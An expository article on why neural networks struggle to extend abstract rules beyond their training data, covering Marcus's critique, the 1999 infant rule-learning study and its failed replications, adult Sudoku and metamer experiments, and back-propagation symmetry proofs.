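# Why neural networks struggle to extend abstract rules to new cases that people find easy

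## What generalising out of distribution means, and the claim about neural networks

People who take up the board game Go often start on a 9-by-9 board and later move to the full 19-by-19 board. They can play on the larger board without new lessons, though weakly, because the rules, such as removing a surrounded group of stones, stay the same. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and beat a champion program in each. But its neural network could not process a Go board of a different size because, as *AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2024) explains, some of its layers accept only input of a fixed length.

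Engineers know how to make a network accept the larger board, but whether it will also play sensibly on that board is a harder question. Researchers call this the problem of out-of-distribution generalisation. It arises whenever a learner has to apply a rule to objects, sizes or settings that its examples did not include.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes on the total, usually after applying a simple nonlinear function to it. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, the units form an input layer, one or more "hidden" layers, and an output layer. Learning usually changes only the weights.

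Training usually starts from random weights, so the first outputs are noise. The network processes an example, and the training program compares its output with the wanted one and computes an error *E*. *Back-propagation* then works backwards from the output layer, by the chain rule of calculus, to find how much *E* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

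w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Then the cycle repeats, often millions of times.

AlphaZero learned in this way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random weights and had it play against itself. They trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, each for 700,000 steps. The error that training reduced included (z − v)², where *v* is the network's forecast of a game's outcome and *z* is the actual outcome. It also included a term that pulled the network's move preferences towards the moves favoured by a search through possible continuations. The procedure doesn't refer to any general principle of Go, and it accepts any weights that reduce the error on the positions that come up in self-play.

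### Two kinds of test

Researchers train a network on one set of examples, the *training set*, and test it on a separate *test set* to find out whether it has done more than memorise. Normally both sets come from the same process or population, called the *training distribution*. Success on new examples from this distribution is *in-distribution generalisation*. *Out-of-distribution generalisation* is success on examples that differ systematically from the training examples, such as new objects, longer sequences or larger boards.

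The second label is loose. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it indicates a mismatch between training and later use but doesn't identify what changed. An important distinction is whether a test changes only the mix of cases, so that inputs that were rare in training become common, or presents inputs from outside the *training space*, the region of possible inputs that the training examples cover. If every picture in training was dark, a light one lies outside that region, however many dark ones the network has processed. *Contextures* (2025), a work on how networks form internal representations, calls out-of-distribution generalisation "extremely hard, both in theory and in practice" in a chapter that covers only the milder case, a changed mix.

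Learning theory is much more developed for generalisation within a distribution than outside it. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three mathematical theories of generalisation, all of which cover the setting in which training and test data are drawn independently from the same distribution. It reports that no guarantees exist in the general case for test data from a different distribution.

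A high score on an ordinary test set doesn't show which rule a network has learned. Suppose a network learns to count from pictures of triangles. "Count the triangles" and "count the objects" give the same answer on every training picture and on every test picture of the same sort, so a network following either rule would get a perfect score. A picture of squares would distinguish the two rules. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Santoro, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) states that the best systems of that time, trained only to count triangles, could still fail to count squares.

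Their own experiment used visual puzzles modelled on IQ tests, where the solver must spot, for example, that the number of shapes grows along a row. Some networks got just above 75% right on new puzzles from the training distribution. The best of them did notably well when the test puzzles combined familiar relations in unfamiliar ways, but much worse when they used values outside the training range, such as light objects after training on dark ones. How well a network generalises out of distribution therefore depends on what changed between training and test.

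### Why the examples never settle the matter

It is tempting to say that a network which fails on squares drew the wrong conclusion from its data. Wrong by what standard? Take three examples of an unknown function: 1 gives 1, 2 gives 2, 3 gives 3. Most people would expect 4 to give 4, having settled on f(x) = x. But consider

g(x) = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

At 1, 2 and 3 the added term is zero, so *g* fits all three examples for any *c*. At 4 it gives 4 + 6c, which is 10 if c = 1 and −2 if c = −1. Other values of *c* can produce any other answer. A fourth example would rule out most of these functions, but a new family would fit all four examples. More data of the same kind reduces the problem within the region the data cover, but not outside it.

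Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by data. The "no free lunch" theorems are its formal counterpart in machine learning. They state that all learners have the same average accuracy when every possible learning problem is weighted equally (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that this is because deductive logic alone does not imply any relationship between data a learner has seen and data it has not.

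Something other than the data must therefore lead a learner to one generalisation rather than others that fit the same examples. This is called *inductive bias*, and a learner without it could not generalise at all. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) traces it to the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the way people prepare the data. AlphaZero, for example, had some inductive bias because its convolutional layers apply the same weights at every point of the board. Silver and colleagues note that this suits Go, whose rules are the same everywhere on the board, better than chess, where a pawn's options depend on its rank. It is thus a matter of degree whether a network has an *unstructured start*, meaning random weights in a general-purpose architecture with no built-in machinery for the task's objects, relations or variables.

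Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are disproportionately simple compared with the full range of possible problems, and that neural networks are likewise biased towards simple functions. If so, the theorems matter less in practice than they seem to. But it is unclear whether the function that is simple for a network is also the one that is simple for a person, and the dispute about rules concerns cases where the two seem to differ.

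In this debate, the "correct" generalisation is the one that people choose. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of neural networks on this point, concedes this in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. In his example, people who have seen a few four-digit binary strings copied, all ending in 0, expect 1111 to give 1111, although 1110 fits the examples just as well. Researchers reasonably adopt the human answer as their standard because they want machines to extend rules as people do, but a network that answers 1110 has made no logical mistake.

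People don't extend everything they learn to every new situation either. The same chapter describes an experiment in which researchers secretly distorted the feedback people got while pointing at targets, but only at one or two locations. People adjusted their aim near those locations and much less at locations further away. Whether people generalise broadly or only to similar situations has to be established case by case.

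### Rules, variables and relations

Where people generalise freely, they behave as if they had an *abstract rule*, which is a relation between variables that holds whatever their values. Indonesian, for example, forms a plural by repeating the noun, so *buku* ("book") becomes *buku-buku*. A speaker can do this at once with a noun they have never met. Remembering earlier plurals doesn't help, because each new noun needs its own plural, and Marcus favours rules of this sort as evidence for that reason. A table that pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve and 3 with Cain also links inputs to outputs, but it contains no rule in this sense and gives no output for an input it doesn't list.

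To apply a rule, a system has to temporarily attach a particular item to a variable, which is called *variable binding*. Given the rule y = x + 2, setting x to 7 makes y 9, and setting x to 3,000 makes y 3,002, even if no one has tried 3,000 before. Conventional computer programs do this constantly, without needing to be trained.

People also apply relations learned in one setting to a second setting whose objects differ but whose relations match. This is *structure-preserving transfer*. The classic account is the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) separates attributes, which belong to one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which hold between two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). In this theory, a person drawing an analogy first pairs each object in the familiar domain with one in the new domain, then drops the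 attributes and tries to keep the relations. For example, someone comparing an atom to the solar system pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet,, keeping the relation "revolves around" but dropping the attribute "yellow".

Not every relation carries over either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass has a counterpart in the atom. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass is connected to attraction and motion, while heat, in this comparison, is connected to nothing else. Overall resemblance matters little. Three is to six as two is to four, and the analogy is no worse if 200 and 400 replace the last pair, even though 3 looks much more like 2 than like 200.

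People can do this, but they don't always. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia article *Analogy*, reports that people often fail to think of a useful parallel unless it looks like the case in front of them. In one study, participants had to build a persuasive argument for a scenario that matched the plot of a popular film they had seen. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% drew on the film; when only the relations matched, 30% did. The ability to map a structure is separate from the ability to remember a relevant one when it is needed.

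### The claim

The worry that neural networks can't generalise in this way is nearly as old as the networks themselves. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, wrote in 1962 that a simple perceptron could learn a relation such as "A above B" only by something like exhaustive rote learning.

Marcus has made the modern version of this claim since 1998. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) criticises systems that do a single task extremely well but cannot handle slightly different circumstances without extensive retraining. His examples are "a board of different size" and a second video game with the same logic but different characters and settings. He holds that multilayer perceptrons trained by back-propagation are good at memorising their training examples and filling in the space between them, but generalise poorly outside that space.

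Marcus's explanation is that back-propagation lowers the error on the training examples, and a function that follows the abstract rule everywhere can have the same low error on those examples as one that follows it only inside the training space. Training therefore does not push the network from the second function to the first. Unlike a network that starts without built-in structure, people are disposed from the start to treat every instance of a variable alike. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function." He proposes a hybrid that joins neural networks to explicit operations over variables, like those in ordinary programs. He adds that success or failure on any given generalisation depends heavily on the set-up, including how the inputs are coded.

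He also applies the argument to today's large language models, which are networks that learn to continue text. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he points to tests in which these models solve small versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, but fail on larger ones. The complaint no longer comes only from critics. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the AI company OpenAI, as arguing that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

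### The reply: structure can be learned

The opposing view accepts that rules need structure but holds that nobody has to build it in. Its best-known slogan comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that exploit more computation have beaten hand-built human knowledge throughout the history of AI. Marcus replies that the successes Sutton cites are in closed domains, such as games and speech recognition, and not in open-ended reasoning about the world.

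Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give a more specific reply in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They argue that modern networks match people in how they combine known parts, produce new combinations and learn from limited data, provided that both are held to the same empirical standards. Part of their evidence comes from meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks until it can learn a new one from a few examples. The network still has an inductive bias, but it acquires that bias through training. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports symbol-like structure inside trained networks that began without it. It cautions that this structure may depend on training data that symbol-using systems produced, and that the networks probably had far more data than a person needs for the same abilities.

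Another difficulty for the critics is that an adult who sits down at a 19 by 19 board does not start from scratch. Ilievski and colleagues attribute people's ability to generalise from few examples to strong prior assumptions that come from evolution, experience or both. If most of those assumptions come from experience, the Go beginner should be compared with a network that has had long earlier training on broad data, known as *pre-training*, rather than one with random weights. If they are largely innate, Marcus has the stronger argument about where structure comes from, but a machine wouldn't necessarily have to get it the same way.

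### Three separate questions

Much of the quarrel comes from treating three questions as one.

A network can *represent* an abstract rule if some setting of its weights computes the rule for every input. The two sides disagree less about whether networks can do this than their rhetoric suggests. Even Marcus rejects the claim that multilayer perceptrons cannot represent rules. For example, a single connection with a weight of exactly 1, feeding a unit that outputs its input unchanged, copies any number.

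Even when the right weights exist, back-propagation may not find them. Whether it does can depend on the network's architecture, how the inputs are coded, which examples are chosen and what the network learned before, so a failure when training starts from random weights is evidence only about training from random weights. The long-standing explanation is really a claim about whether training finds the right weights, not whether they exist.

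Whether the strongest current systems generalise as people do is a separate question. A large language model has been pre-trained on an enormous body of text, and in many tests it can also use tools or write out intermediate steps. Its success on a new puzzle would therefore not refute a claim about small networks with random weights, nor would its failure confirm it. It is also often hard to establish that a puzzle lies outside the training distribution, because the training data is so large.

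## Experiments on people: how fast and how far they extend a rule

Nobody can list everything an adult has seen, so psychologists who study whether people extend rules to new cases either invent material that participants cannot have seen before or test infants, who have had less experience. The best-known experiment of this kind tests infants on invented material.

### Seven-month-olds and invented sentences

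In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) played babies about two minutes of synthesised speech made up of three-syllable "sentences". For half the babies, every sentence had the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" or "li na li", and for the other half, ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The babies then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". One kind fitted the pattern they had heard and the other broke it.

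Babies can't report what sounds odd to them, so the experimenters timed how long the babies looked towards the sound of a sentence. Each baby sat on a parent's lap in a booth with a light on either side. When the baby turned towards a flashing light, a speaker behind the light repeated one test sentence until the baby looked away for two seconds or 15 seconds had passed. The experimenters expected babies who had learned the pattern to look longer when a sentence broke it.

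They ran three versions of the experiment, with 16 infants in each:

| Patterns | Mean looking time, pattern kept | Mean looking time, pattern broken | Infants who looked longer when the pattern was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, with speech sounds controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

The control for speech sounds removed an overlap between the training and test syllables. Some consonants, such as *b* and *g*, are voiced (the vocal cords vibrate), while others, such as *p* and *k*, are not. Some ABA training sentences followed the sequence voiced, unvoiced, voiced, and so did the ABA test sentences, so a baby could have learned that sequence instead of the rule. In the controlled version, every training syllable began with a voiced consonant, so the mix of voiced and unvoiced consonants in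 test sentences such as "ba po ba" lay outside the training space.

A baby could also tell ABB from ABA just by noticing a doubled syllable, since only ABB has one. Comparing AAB with ABB ruled out this explanation because both contain a doubled syllable. But Marcus and colleagues admit that a baby who listened only to the last two syllables could still tell AAB from ABB by noticing whether those two matched.

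A simple kind of statistical learning cannot explain these results. Other researchers had shown that eight-month-olds learn *transitional probabilities*, meaning how likely one syllable is to follow another. But training provides no such probabilities for syllables that never occurred in it, so by that measure "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" are equally strange. Marcus and colleagues also simulated a simple recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, and it too failed to distinguish the two kinds of sentence. They concluded that infants extract rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

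Defenders of neural networks accepted that the babies had generalised but denied that looking times could show how. The syllables might have differed in something nobody had measured, such as loudness, so that an AAB sentence ran loud, loud, soft in both training and the test. Or babies' hearing might automatically register whether a sound is the same as the one before. They would then hear AAB as "same, different" and ABB as "different, same", whatever the syllables were, and could learn the pattern by ordinary statistical learning.

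Marcus and colleagues had partly anticipated this. To recognise a repeat of a sound it has never met, a system must store the first sound and compare the second with it, and they argued that most neural network models of language and cognition had no mechanism for doing so. The two sides were therefore closer than they seemed, since both needed something that compares syllables regardless of what the syllables are. They disagreed about whether to call this a rule or a feature of the input, which is partly a question of wording. They also disagreed about whether ordinary learning could produce it, which can't be settled by measuring looking times.

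### The infant result has not held up

This argument relied on the finding that babies look longer when the pattern breaks. Later work narrowed that finding and then put it in doubt. Marcus, Fernandes and Johnson (2007) found that infants learned such patterns from speech but not from tones, instrument sounds or animal noises, unless they had heard the pattern in speech first.

*The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2019) pooled 20 reports covering 1,318 infants. The average difference in looking time was 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.40. The original differences were much larger, at 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19, according to the protocol for *ManyBabies 3* by Visser, Geambasu and colleagues.

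Rabagliati and colleagues nevertheless thought the effect was real, because the statistically significant p-values clustered near zero. If researchers had only been publishing chance results, those values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Infants also did better with material that meant something to them, such as speech or pictures of dogs, than with tones and abstract shapes.

Two large replications then found no evidence of rule learning. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (2023) tested 96 infants in four laboratories with the original sounds and procedure, and the infants looked equally long whether or not a sentence fitted the pattern. *ManyBabies 3*, a 2025 preprint, tested 839 infants in 30 laboratories, and its statistical analysis strongly favoured the absence of any effect. *Brief Report: Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?* retested 86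 of these infants six months later and found no evidence of rule learning at either age.

Infants may still learn such rules, and looking times may be too crude to reveal it. Some studies in this field took longer looking at the *familiar* pattern as the sign of learning, so the measure is only loosely tied to what a baby knows. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of a decade of multi-laboratory projects, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) warn that larger samples alone cannot fix some limitations of infant methods. Neither large replication repeated the comparison of AAB with ABB, where the original difference was biggest. Even so, the 1999 study is no longer good evidence that seven-month-olds learn abstract rules. This removes important evidence for Marcus's view that people are disposed from the start to treat every instance of a variable alike.

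### Adults and a Sudoku technique

Adults can give answers and explain them. In *Systematic human learning and generalization from a brief tutorial with explanatory feedback*, Nam and McClelland (2021) taught a reasoning technique to people who did not know Sudoku. They recruited online and kept 271 of the 1,985 people who entered, turning most away because they had some experience with Sudoku or skill at it.

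In Sudoku, every row, column and 3-by-3 box of a 9-by-9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Participants had to fill a single green cell in a highlighted row or column. The technique, called the *hidden single*, is to find a digit that can go nowhere else in that row or column. Suppose the highlighted row has no 3 yet. If every empty cell in the row except the green one shares a column or box with a 3, the row's 3 must go in the green cell.

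Nam and McClelland built the puzzles so that shortcuts would fail. The right digit appeared three times in the grid, but so did a decoy. Someone who noticed only that these two digits were the most common, and guessed between them, would be right half the time.

The tutorial walked each participant through one puzzle without stating the method in general terms. Participants then worked through 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after every mistake. These puzzles all used the same highlighted line and the same green cell, and drew the answer and the decoy from the same four digits. In the 64 test puzzles that followed, the digits, the cell and the direction of the line (row or column) could all change, and participants learned only whether each answer was right.

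By the end of practice, 88 of the 271 participants had a predicted accuracy above 80%, the criterion for having mastered the technique. Nam and McClelland call them solvers. About 20 others learned it later. The solvers learned quickly. A statistical model of their answers suggests that 35% were already using a successful strategy on the first practice puzzle, 55% by the third and 94% by the tenth.

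How well the technique transferred depended on what had changed:

- New digits made no detectable difference to accuracy or speed. Solvers behaved as if any digit could fill the role of answer or decoy, which is what binding an item to a variable would look like from outside.
- A switch between rows and columns slowed them by about 25% over the first 16 test puzzles, from 19.6 to 24.4 seconds, and probably cost a little accuracy. Over the remaining 48 puzzles they were only about 4% slower.
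- A new position for the green cell slowed them by 6 to 8%, and accuracy in the later puzzles was 93% instead of 95%. The practised position remained the likeliest one throughout the test, so it made some sense to keep looking there first.

Even the adults who succeeded treated some changes as relevant. They needed a moment to work out that a column is a row turned on its side.

Nam and McClelland compared this with a recurrent relational network, which has built-in links between cells that share a row, column or box. On puzzles of the same kind, these links let it handle new lines and new positions without error. It failed badly on digits that were absent from its training, because nothing in its design made digits interchangeable.

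Most of the people who failed had settled on guessing between the two common digits, and most of those kept guessing through the test, although they knew they were wrong about half the time. Unlike the solvers, they could rarely describe a method that worked. Two raters read the written explanations of participants who had solved a final puzzle, and judged 79% of those from consistent solvers to be valid, against 12% of those from people who had been guessing. A quarter of the consistent solvers gave vague accounts, so people can master the technique without being able to state it. But solvers with clear accounts did better on the test puzzles, even though they had been less accurate during practice, which suggests that an explicit rule helps most when the cases change.

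The other difference was schooling. High-school algebra and geometry each predicted success, and none of the 40 people who reported taking neither course became a solver. Nam and McClelland suggest that mathematics lessons train people to learn from explanations and to justify their answers. People who are good at this sort of reasoning may also take more mathematics, and a survey can't separate the two explanations. The study excluded everyone who had already taken up Sudoku, so the one-third success rate is not an estimate for adults in general.

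### Separating rules from statistics

A person who gets new puzzles right may have learned the rule or patterns that usually accompany it. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) devised a way to distinguish the two and applied it to both people and networks.

Their task was a game on a 7-by-7 grid of tiles, all covered except one red tile. Players clicked tiles to reveal them as red or blue, trying to uncover all the red tiles while hitting as few blue ones as possible. On some boards the red tiles followed one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle, a symmetrical figure, or a shape and its copy. A player who recognised the rule could work out where the remaining red tiles must be.

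For each rule, Kumar and colleagues also made boards that had nearly the same statistics but did not come from the rule. They call these *metamers*, after the term in colour vision for lights that differ physically but look the same. The procedure had two stages. First they trained a small network on boards that followed the rule, hiding one tile at a time, until it could predict the hidden tile's colour from the other 48 with an accuracy of 95 to 99%. Then they generated new boards from its predictions:

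1. Start with a board coloured at random.
2. Hide one tile and have the network estimate the probability that it is red.
3. Colour the tile red with that probability, and otherwise blue.
4. Do the same for every other tile, then go over the whole board again, 20 times in all.

The finished boards had about the same balance of red and blue as the originals, and neighbouring tiles and runs of three matched about as often. Only the pyramid and symmetry boards showed significant differences, in the counts of pairs and triples. But the red tiles on a "rectangle" metamer did not have to form a rectangle. A player who relies on how often red tiles sit next to each other should do about equally well on both kinds of board, but one who relies on the rule should do worse on the metamers.

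Kumar and colleagues tested 800 people, 50 on each of the eight rules and 50 on each of the eight sets of metamers. The networks were meta-learners, each trained for two million games on one kind of board and then tested on new boards of that kind. People got only a short introduction. They did better on rule boards than on metamers, while the reverse was true of the networks, and both differences were significant. People beat the networks on seven of the eight rules. The networks beat people on seven of the eight sets of metamers, although the difference over all eight sets together was not significant. Three other architectures, one of them a transformer (the design behind today's language models), also did better on metamers overall.

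Individual moves fit the same pattern. On one half-finished symmetrical board, the network tended to click a tile that had to be blue by symmetry, while most people clicked one that had to be red.

This pattern had exceptions. People did no better on symmetrical boards than on their metamers, perhaps because the symmetry was hard to spot, and the main network did better on the rule boards for rectangles and crosses. The method may also have raised the networks' scores on metamers. In principle, a generating network with perfect predictions would reproduce boards that obey the rule, so the metamers differ from the originals only where that network's predictions were imperfect. They may therefore contain just the regularities that other networks also learn easily. The finding that people did better with the rule than without it doesn't depend on this.

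### Where people stop generalising

People's learning doesn't always extend beyond the cases they practised. In the pointing experiment with distorted feedback, it weakened with distance from those cases, much as Marcus says a trained network's learning does. This may be sensible for reaching, since an error in one direction needn't mean an error in every direction. However, the people in the experiment were not applying an abstract rule.

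In other cases people hold on to a simple rule that doesn't work. The Sudoku guessers did this for dozens of puzzles. People may have made a similar mistake on the metamer boards, clicking where they expected a neat shape to continue when it often didn't. Kumar and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it would explain why trained networks beat people on most of those boards. Nam and McClelland note that even in formal logic people can break basic laws of valid inference, and that how they reason depends on what the argument is about.

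People have also already learned a great deal before they take part in these experiments. A seven-month-old has heard speech every day, so if babies do learn patterns more easily from speech than from tones, an inborn bias or months of practice could explain it. The adults who uncovered red tiles had seen rectangles, crosses and trees all their lives, while the networks had seen only the boards. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether people's preference for rules is innate or learned, and accept that training on large and varied data might give a simple network the same ability.

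The Sudoku study shows most clearly how much earlier learning people bring to a new rule. A solver who needed three practice puzzles had also worked through a tutorial in plain English and had used digits since childhood. Every solver had taken high-school algebra or geometry, so the three puzzles were only the last step in a long education.

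## Proofs about back-propagation and rules

When a trained network fails on a new case, more examples or more layers might have helped. For some simple networks, a proof can show whether they would have. The back-propagation equations determine what a network can learn about inputs absent from training, and Marcus's best-known argument applies them to a task small enough to work through by hand.

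### Copying four digits

The task is to copy a four-digit binary string. Every training example ends in 0, and the test string ends in 1:

| | Input | Wanted output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 |
| Test | 1111 | ? |

Marcus ran simulations of this task in 1998 and describes them in *Relations between Variables*. His network had four input units, a small hidden layer and four output units. After training on strings that ended in 0, it generally produced 1110 instead of the 1111 that people expect.

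The reason is easiest to see without the hidden layer. Let x_i be the activity of input unit *i*, which is 1 or 0 according to the digit, and let w_ji be the weight on the connection from input unit *i* to output unit *j*. Each output unit adds up what reaches it:

y_j = w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + w_j3·x_3 + w_j4·x_4

If t_j is the wanted output and the error is E = ½ Σ (t_j − y_j)², the chain rule gives this update for each weight:

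change in w_ji = η · (t_j − y_j) · x_i

Because of the factor x_i, a weight cannot change while its input unit is at 0. Marcus calls this *input independence*, because what the network learns about the other digits does not change the connections from a unit that stays at 0. The factor (t_j − y_j) is the error of output unit *j* alone, so updates to the weights into that unit do not depend on the errors of the other output units. He calls this *output independence*, and the two together *training independence*.

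Here is one update for the training item 1010, with η = 0.1 and made-up starting weights. Output 1 starts at 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and should be 1, so its error is 0.4. Output 4 starts at 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and should be 0, so its error is −0.3.

| Connection | Weight before | Input | Output unit's error | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 to output 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.04 | 0.24 |
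| Digit 2 to output 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Digit 3 to output 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.04 | 0.44 |
| Digit 4 to output 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Digit 1 to output 4 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Digit 2 to output 4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Digit 3 to output 4 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| Digit 4 to output 4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |

The network now does slightly better on 1010, with output 1 up to 0.68 and output 4 down to 0.24. But the weight from digit 4 to output 4, which would have to be 1 for true copying, is still −0.2. No other training example will change it, because digit 4 is 0 in all of them.

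If training continues until the network copies all four examples perfectly, output 4 gives 0 for 1110. The string 1111 differs only in its last digit, so output 4 gives 0 + (−0.2) = −0.2, which is closer to 0 than to 1. Output 1 gives 1 for 1110 and 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 for 1111, which is closer to 1. If the untouched weights into outputs 2 and 3 are also small, the network's answer for 1111 is 1110. A starting weight above 0.5 from digit 4 to output 4 would have produced the right last digit, but only by luck. Many training programs add a penalty on large weights (*regularisation*), which would pull this weight towards 0.

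With a hidden layer, the weights from digit 4 to the hidden units are still updated in proportion to x_4, which is always 0 in training, so they don't change either. The effect at the output is less clear, because the errors of all four output units help shape the hidden units they share. Marcus replies that the network must still learn the connections from the hidden units to output 4, which depend on a target that is always 0, and that the shared influence "turns out not to be enough". He bases this on reasoning and simulations, not a proof. He also relies on simulations for an input stuck at a nonzero value, where the weights do change.

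Another of his simulations shows that the problem can also affect units that were active during training. The network had to copy the four digits when an extra input unit was on and invert them when it was off, so that 1110 became 0001. He trained it to invert all 16 strings but to copy only those ending in 0. Digit 4 was 1 in half of the inversion examples, and output 4 often had to be 1 as well, but the network still could not copy 1111.

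### What Marcus concedes

The calculation depends on giving each digit its own unit. Read as binary numbers, the same four examples are 10, 4, 14 and 0. Suppose a network has one input unit for the whole number and one output unit, joined by a single weight *w*, so that y = wx. Training on any of these examples except 0 moves *w* towards 1, and the network then extends the rule to a number outside the training examples, mapping 15 (1111 in binary) to 15.

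Marcus himself concedes this. Leaving aside some caveats about the units used, he holds that a network with one unit per variable must represent such a rule, because it can learn only which multiple of the input to output. It could therefore never learn a phone book, where the numbers follow no pattern. A network with several units per variable can learn either the rule or the phone book, and Marcus sees this flexibility as the source of the trouble.

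He does not blame the learning algorithm either, since no example in the training data ends in 1. He considers the answer 1110 a defect only in a model of something that people generalise freely.

His argument applies to *one-to-one* functions, in which every new input needs a new output, as with copying or the Indonesian plural. Parity (whether a number is odd or even) is not one-to-one, because many numbers share the same answer.

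Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, explain why copying looks so easy to people. People would find it much harder to extend the mapping to a symbol they hadn't seen if the digits were replaced with arbitrary symbols, different at each position, and the order of the output were shuffled, so that "!h*7@" had to become "8j?:y". An ordinary network always faces this harder task, because each input unit connects to every output unit and nothing marks the fourth output as the partner of the fourth input.

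### The symmetry proof

Because the arrangement of the units makes no difference, a more general proof is possible, which also covers hidden layers. Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, consider an artificial language of two-letter words. A learner is taught that CC, AA, HH, EE and RR are good words and that GA, EH, RA, ER and MG are bad, and must then rate YY and YZ. People would presumably accept YY and reject YZ.

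Write L(D, w) for the rating that a learner gives to the word *w* after training on the data *D*. Let σ be a change that replaces Y with Z, and Z with Y, whenever either is the second letter of a word, and leaves every other word alone. It turns YY into YZ. The proof assumes that:

- the change leaves the training data as they were, so σ(D) = D, which is true here because no training word has Y or Z as its second letter;
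- the learner is indifferent to the change, so L(σ(D), σ(w)) = L(D, w), meaning that if someone applies the change to both the training data and the test word, the rating stays the same.

It follows that

L(D, YY) = L(σ(D), σ(YY)) = L(D, YZ).

The first equality comes from the learner's indifference and the second from the unchanged data. The learner gives YY and YZ the same rating, so it cannot have learned the rule.

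If a learner has trained only on double letters, and its design treats the first and second letters alike, it has no basis for rating BA above AB. That is fairly intuitive. Surprisingly, the same reasoning applies to YY and YZ, which look very different to people.

Whether the swap makes a difference to a network depends on how the input encodes the letters. In a *one-hot code*, each letter has its own unit in each position, so a two-letter word needs 52 units, 26 for each position, and exactly two of them are on. Swapping Y and Z in second position means swapping the last two units. Before training, the weights from those two units are random numbers from the same distribution, and the update equations don't depend on the order of the units. Swapping the two units before training would therefore produce statistically the same networks.

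They would be the same only statistically, because each network starts from different random weights. One trained network may rate YY above YZ, but another is just as likely to do the reverse. Tupper and Shahriari therefore prove a second version for learners that involve chance, in which the *average* ratings of the two words are equal.

They checked this with networks of one, two and three hidden layers. The training words were the 24 doubles from AA to XX, rated 1, and 48 mismatched pairs of the same letters, rated 0. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different random numbers. With a one-hot code and one hidden layer, the networks gave AA an average rating near 1 but YY and ZZ only about 0.3. The networks rated YY, ZZ, YZ and ZY the same to within statistical error, and extra layers didn't help.

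Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, use the same symmetry to prove a lower bound on the error. Suppose the right answers are +1 for two identical symbols and −1 for two different ones. A network whose average output is the same for YY and YZ can do no better than to output 0 for both, so its expected squared error on at least one of them is 1 or more. More training on other symbols doesn't lower this bound. They also note that a multilayer perceptron can approximate any function, so some weights would give the right answers, but gradient descent, which takes repeated small downhill steps, doesn't find them from this starting point.

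### What the proof assumes

Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, worked out which learners are indifferent to the swap. For networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, they need the following conditions:

- The input affects the network only through the weighted sums that enter its first layer. This is true of most networks.
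- The swap doesn't alter the distribution of the random starting weights in that layer. Independent draws from one bell curve centred on zero satisfy this. The starting weights of the later layers can have any distribution but must be independent of those in the first.
- The choice of training batches doesn't depend on the current weights.
- Any penalty on the first layer's weights is a penalty on the sum of their squares.
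- The error, including any penalty, changes smoothly with the weights.

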